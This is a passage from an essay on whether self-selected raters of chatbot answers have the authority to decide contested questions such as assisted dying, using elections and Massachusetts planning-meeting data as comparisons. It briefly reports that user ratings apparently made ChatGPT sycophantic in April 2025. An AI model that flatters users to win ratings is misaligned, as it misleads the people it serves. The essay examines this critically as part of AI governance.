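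### Elections also count only those who turn up

Defenders of volunteer ratings can reply that voters are self-selected too. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, put turnout in the 2020 American election at about 67 percent of adult citizens. The winner still became president of everyone, including the roughly one third who didn't vote. If a president has authority despite low turnout, it isn't obvious why raters should lack it because few users rate.

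The reply would succeed if elections got their authority from the resemblance between voters and the public. They get it mostly from other things.

Voters know what they are deciding. In the assisted dying case, by contrast, some of the 60 percent may have agreed with the argument and others may have liked its warmth or length, but none of them was deciding whether the chatbot should take sides with everybody. Thumbs ratings also apparently helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025, although nobody had asked those users whether it should flatter people.

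Each voter also has one vote, but people who rate often usually have more influence than people who rate once. This is the easiest difference to remove, because a company can give every account equal weight.

The right to vote protects people even when they don't use it. Someone who stays at home this year can vote next time, which gives candidates a reason not to ignore them. People who don't use a chatbot can't rate it, so its maker doesn't have the same reason to consider them. Elections don't protect everyone this way either, since they exclude children and usually foreign residents, and a government's decisions also affect people in other countries. The problem is even harder for a chatbot with users all over the world, because it has no agreed electorate.

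An election result binds the losers and the officials who would rather ignore it, and a later election can reverse it. A chatbot company, by contrast, decides how heavily to weigh its users' ratings and may overrule them, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic update. That decision was probably right, but the raters didn't make it. Cooper and Zafiroglu also note that ChatGPT users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it. They could ask the question again, but the model would probably produce a different answer.

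A company could close much of this gap by asking its users directly whether the chatbot should take sides on assisted dying, giving each verified user one vote, promising to follow the result and repeating the vote a year later. Low turnout would then be no more damaging than it is in a council election. The voters would still be self-selected, but they could reasonably claim to have decided the matter for users as a whole.

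Self-selected raters could not settle the question for people who don't use the product, and there would also be some doubt about whether a majority should decide it at all. When citizens vote to legalise assisted dying, they change the law, but they don't usually authorise officials to argue for it with everyone who asks for information about it.

### Who speaks at local planning meetings

Unequal participation is a problem for democracies as well as for chatbot companies. The political scientist Arend Lijphart thought unequal turnout was serious enough to justify compulsory voting. Research by Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, among others, has found that better-off people participate more in politics, as do older people, who tend to have more time for it. Activities that demand more effort than voting can attract an even narrower group.

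Planning meetings in Massachusetts are a good example because the law requires detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of each member of the public who speaks. For *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) collected the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. In hearings about projects with more than one new home, they found 3,123 speakers and matched 83 percent of them to the voter register.

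| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections in which they voted | 50% | 27% |
| Registered Democrats | 32% | 32% |

The voter file doesn't record who owns a home, so the team checked property records for one town, Arlington. Homeowners made up 78 percent of the town's 85 speakers and 61 percent of its population.

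The speakers' opinions were more skewed than their ages. About 63 percent of comments opposed the proposed housing, and only 15 percent supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56 percent of voters in the same towns voted to keep a state law that helps developers build affordable homes. In Cambridge, where support for the law was highest at 80 percent, only 40 percent of comments supported the proposed housing.

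The 41-point difference between 56 and 15 percent overstates the effect of self-selection. People can sincerely support a housing law and still object to a building next door, and the vote took place several years before the comments. But Einstein and colleagues have a plausible explanation for much of the difference. A new building burdens its neighbours, who have a strong reason to attend meetings, while its benefits are spread thinly over many people, some of whom don't yet live in the town.

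Matching the speakers to the public by age wouldn't have removed the difference, because older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project. Their reason for coming set the speakers apart. The same could happen in the assisted dying case if people who feel strongly about the subject are more likely to ask about it and to rate the reply.

These speakers had no formal power, but they changed what towns built. In Cambridge, a developer proposed turning an abandoned warehouse into four homes. After neighbours objected, the planning board asked for more studies, and three months later the developer returned with a plan for three homes and twice as many parking spaces for each. In Worcester, a proposal for 36 flats was cut to 24, then dropped when the neighbours remained opposed. A company that describes its ratings as only advice may likewise end up following them, especially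 if it gets little other feedback.

Martin and Venugopal used software to transcribe council meetings in 115 California cities and matched more than 100,000 speakers to voter records. In any year, about one registered voter in a thousand spoke at a meeting. An estimated 62 percent of speakers were non-Hispanic white, compared with 46 percent of other registered voters, a difference of 16 points. Nationally, the white share of people who voted exceeded the white share of adult citizens by 4 points in 2020 and 7 points in 2022. The two comparisons have different baselines, and some names, particularly African ones, were harder for the software to match. But speakers seem to differ from the public considerably more than voters do, so accepting some inequality in elections doesn't justify accepting an unlimited amount.

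Making it easier to speak may not make the speakers much more representative. When cities stopped letting people take part in public meetings by video or telephone, fewer people spoke, but the make-up of the speakers didn't clearly change. A more prominent feedback button might similarly bring in more of the same sort of people.

Einstein and colleagues are unsure how wrong it is that neighbours, the people most affected by a project, are the most likely to speak, and they point out that cities once let developers ignore such people. Heavy users of a chatbot could similarly argue that its tone and speed affect them most. They have a weaker case on assisted dying, where patients, families and doctors have the most at stake, because using a chatbot every day doesn't put someone in any of those groups.

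Council meetings also have a safeguard that chatbot ratings lack. After the public has spoken, elected members make the decision, and they are accountable to the people who stayed at home as well. When a chatbot company acts on its ratings, no one involved in the decision has a comparable duty to the people who didn't submit any.

### People who are affected but never use a chatbot

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and they don't need a say in decisions that make little difference to them, such as whether it answers in bullet points or paragraphs. They have a stronger claim to a say in how it discusses assisted dying. A dying man may never have opened a chatbot, but his daughter or doctor may consult one about him. If millions of people hear the same argument from a chatbot in private, it may also influence how they vote on a law that will apply to him.

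A person's claim to a say in a decision depends on how it could affect him, whether or not he has bought or tried the product. Only users can press feedback buttons, so someone who avoids chatbots because he objects to them would have to become a user to complain that way.

One objection is that newspapers affect people who don't read them, and nobody thinks non-readers should choose the editorials. But a newspaper publishes its editorials where critics can see and answer them, and it normally presents them as its own opinion. A chatbot makes its argument in private and adapts it to each person. If the company defends that argument by saying it reflects what people want, it has to explain which people it means.

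The company could avoid this by dropping the claim. It could announce that its managers favour assisted dying and that the chatbot will argue for it. Many people would object, but they would know that the managers were responsible, and the company could no longer defend the position by pointing to its raters.

Giving every affected person a vote would be impractical, and many wouldn't want one, but organisations could speak for some of them. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to involve groups and institutions that represent the people a model is likely to affect significantly. For assisted dying, these might include hospices, disability organisations and religious bodies. Such organisations have self-selection problems too, but their members can complain or leave, and rival organisations can dispute what they say.

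### Why isolated ratings don't form a public

Cooper and Zafiroglu raise a further objection that would apply even if everyone affected used a chatbot and rated its answers. They think of a public as people who come together over a shared concern and can pursue it over time. In their view, ChatGPT's feedback features collect separate reactions from people who can't see or answer one another. The company decides what to ask about and what to do with the replies, so the resulting "public" exists to deal with the company's concerns.

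In the assisted dying case, a user who fears that sick people will feel pressure to die and a user who watched a parent suffer might both rate the answer. Neither would learn the other's reasons. If one of them later changed their mind, the old rating would stand. The company would receive only a count of preferences, although the reasons might have suggested a better answer than either version.

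This is why Cooper and Zafiroglu think that recruiting more raters, and more varied ones, misses the main problem. They would prefer lasting arrangements for people to discuss what chatbots are for, and they suggest workshops in fields such as education, health care and journalism. They consider the discussions that AI companies have sponsored better than feedback buttons but still too narrow. OpenAI has funded research on "democratic inputs", Anthropic has used a public process to draft principles for Claude, and Meta has held community forums. All of these dealt with how a model should respond, leaving earlier decisions about its development to the company. Most also assumed that agreement was possible and desirable, which may not be true on a subject like assisted dying.

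Voters and raters both answer alone, but voters usually go through a campaign first, and raters have no such preparation. During a campaign, voters hear opposing arguments, know that everyone else is answering the same question and can organise with people who agree with them.

Many raters may not want to take part in discussion groups. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 80 percent of respondents did not report sharing feedback about ChatGPT anywhere outside its interface. Some might have joined a discussion if they had thought the company would listen, but others probably just wanted a better answer. Discussion groups would also be self-selected. If one side stays away, as supporters of new housing mostly did in Massachusetts, the people who come will learn little from talking to one another.

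### Evidence, consumer choice and authority

Much of the disagreement about volunteer raters arises because people use the same ratings for different purposes, each of which needs a different justification. A rating can serve as evidence of an answer's quality, as a consumer's choice of product, or as an attempt to decide how a chatbot should treat everyone.

A rater can supply evidence without anyone's permission, but she needs to be in a position to judge, and the company needs some idea of how her judgement might mislead it. A dozen palliative care doctors would be a very poor sample of the public but could reliably spot medical errors in an answer about assisted dying. Users could tell the company whether the answer was clear, or whether it seemed cold to someone who had just received a diagnosis. If this evidence turns out to be wrong, the company can look for better evidence, and it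 remains responsible for what it does in the meantime. The 60 percent result is also evidence of which answer these users liked, but not of whether assisted dying is right.

Consumer choice needs even less agreement from other people, as long as the chooser gets what she chose and her choice doesn't burden others much. Someone who wants a chatbot that argues with her can pick one, just as she can buy a newspaper with strong opinions. The 60 percent figure would be a good reason for the company to offer this as a setting, which the 40 percent could leave off.

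Training on the ratings is different because one person's choice then changes what others get, as it did when Meta trained a chatbot to earn more hearts. If the company in the assisted dying case made the version that takes sides its default, the 40 percent would also get it, as would people who had never rated anything. They could switch to another chatbot, but only if they noticed the change and had a good alternative, which a pupil whose school supplies the chatbot might not have.

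When a company lets ratings settle a decision that affects other people, it is using them as authority. People who disagree with the outcome can fairly ask why they should accept it, and "most raters liked it" is a weak answer. The company would have a better answer if it could say that everyone affected knew what was at issue, had an equal chance to influence the decision, and can get it changed. Ratings used as evidence don't need this justification because they leave the decision open, and consumer choices don't need it because most of their consequences fall on the person choosing.

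The company still has to choose how its chatbot responds when a user asks about assisted dying. Setting out both sides is a sensible default, partly because Stray and colleagues found that people on opposite sides of contested issues approved of balanced answers about equally, which is evidence that both camps can accept them. The company remains responsible for deciding which issues count as contested and which arguments deserve to be included.

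Volunteers could gain authority over such a decision, but not just by rating responses. They would also need a mandate or open recognition from the people affected, and a promise from the company to listen. A recruited panel has the advantage of resembling those people, but it needs nearly all of the same things. The table compares the three kinds of rater as companies and websites typically use them.

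| Condition | Thumbs users | Arena voters | Recruited panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble the public | Doubtful; only users can rate | Unknown; few records of who they are | Fairly closely, if the recruiter takes care |
| Know what they are deciding | No; the button concerns one answer | Partly; they know that votes rank models | Only if the recruiter explains how the company will use the results |
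| Have an equal say | No, unless the company caps or reweights ratings | No; there is no limit on votes | Usually, if each person gets the same number of tasks |
| Everyone affected has a right or an equal chance to take part | No | No; the site is open to adults who go online and find it | Only with random selection from everyone affected |
| Have a mandate or recognition from those affected | No | No; the site makes the claim for them | No, unless a law or an agreed process provides it |
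| Answer to those affected | No | No | No; they answer to whoever pays them |
| Produce a result that binds the company | No | No; votes set the ranking, but developers may ignore it | Only if the company commits itself beforehand |
| Can reverse the result later | No; only the company can | Partly; new votes can change the ranking | Only if the company calls another panel |
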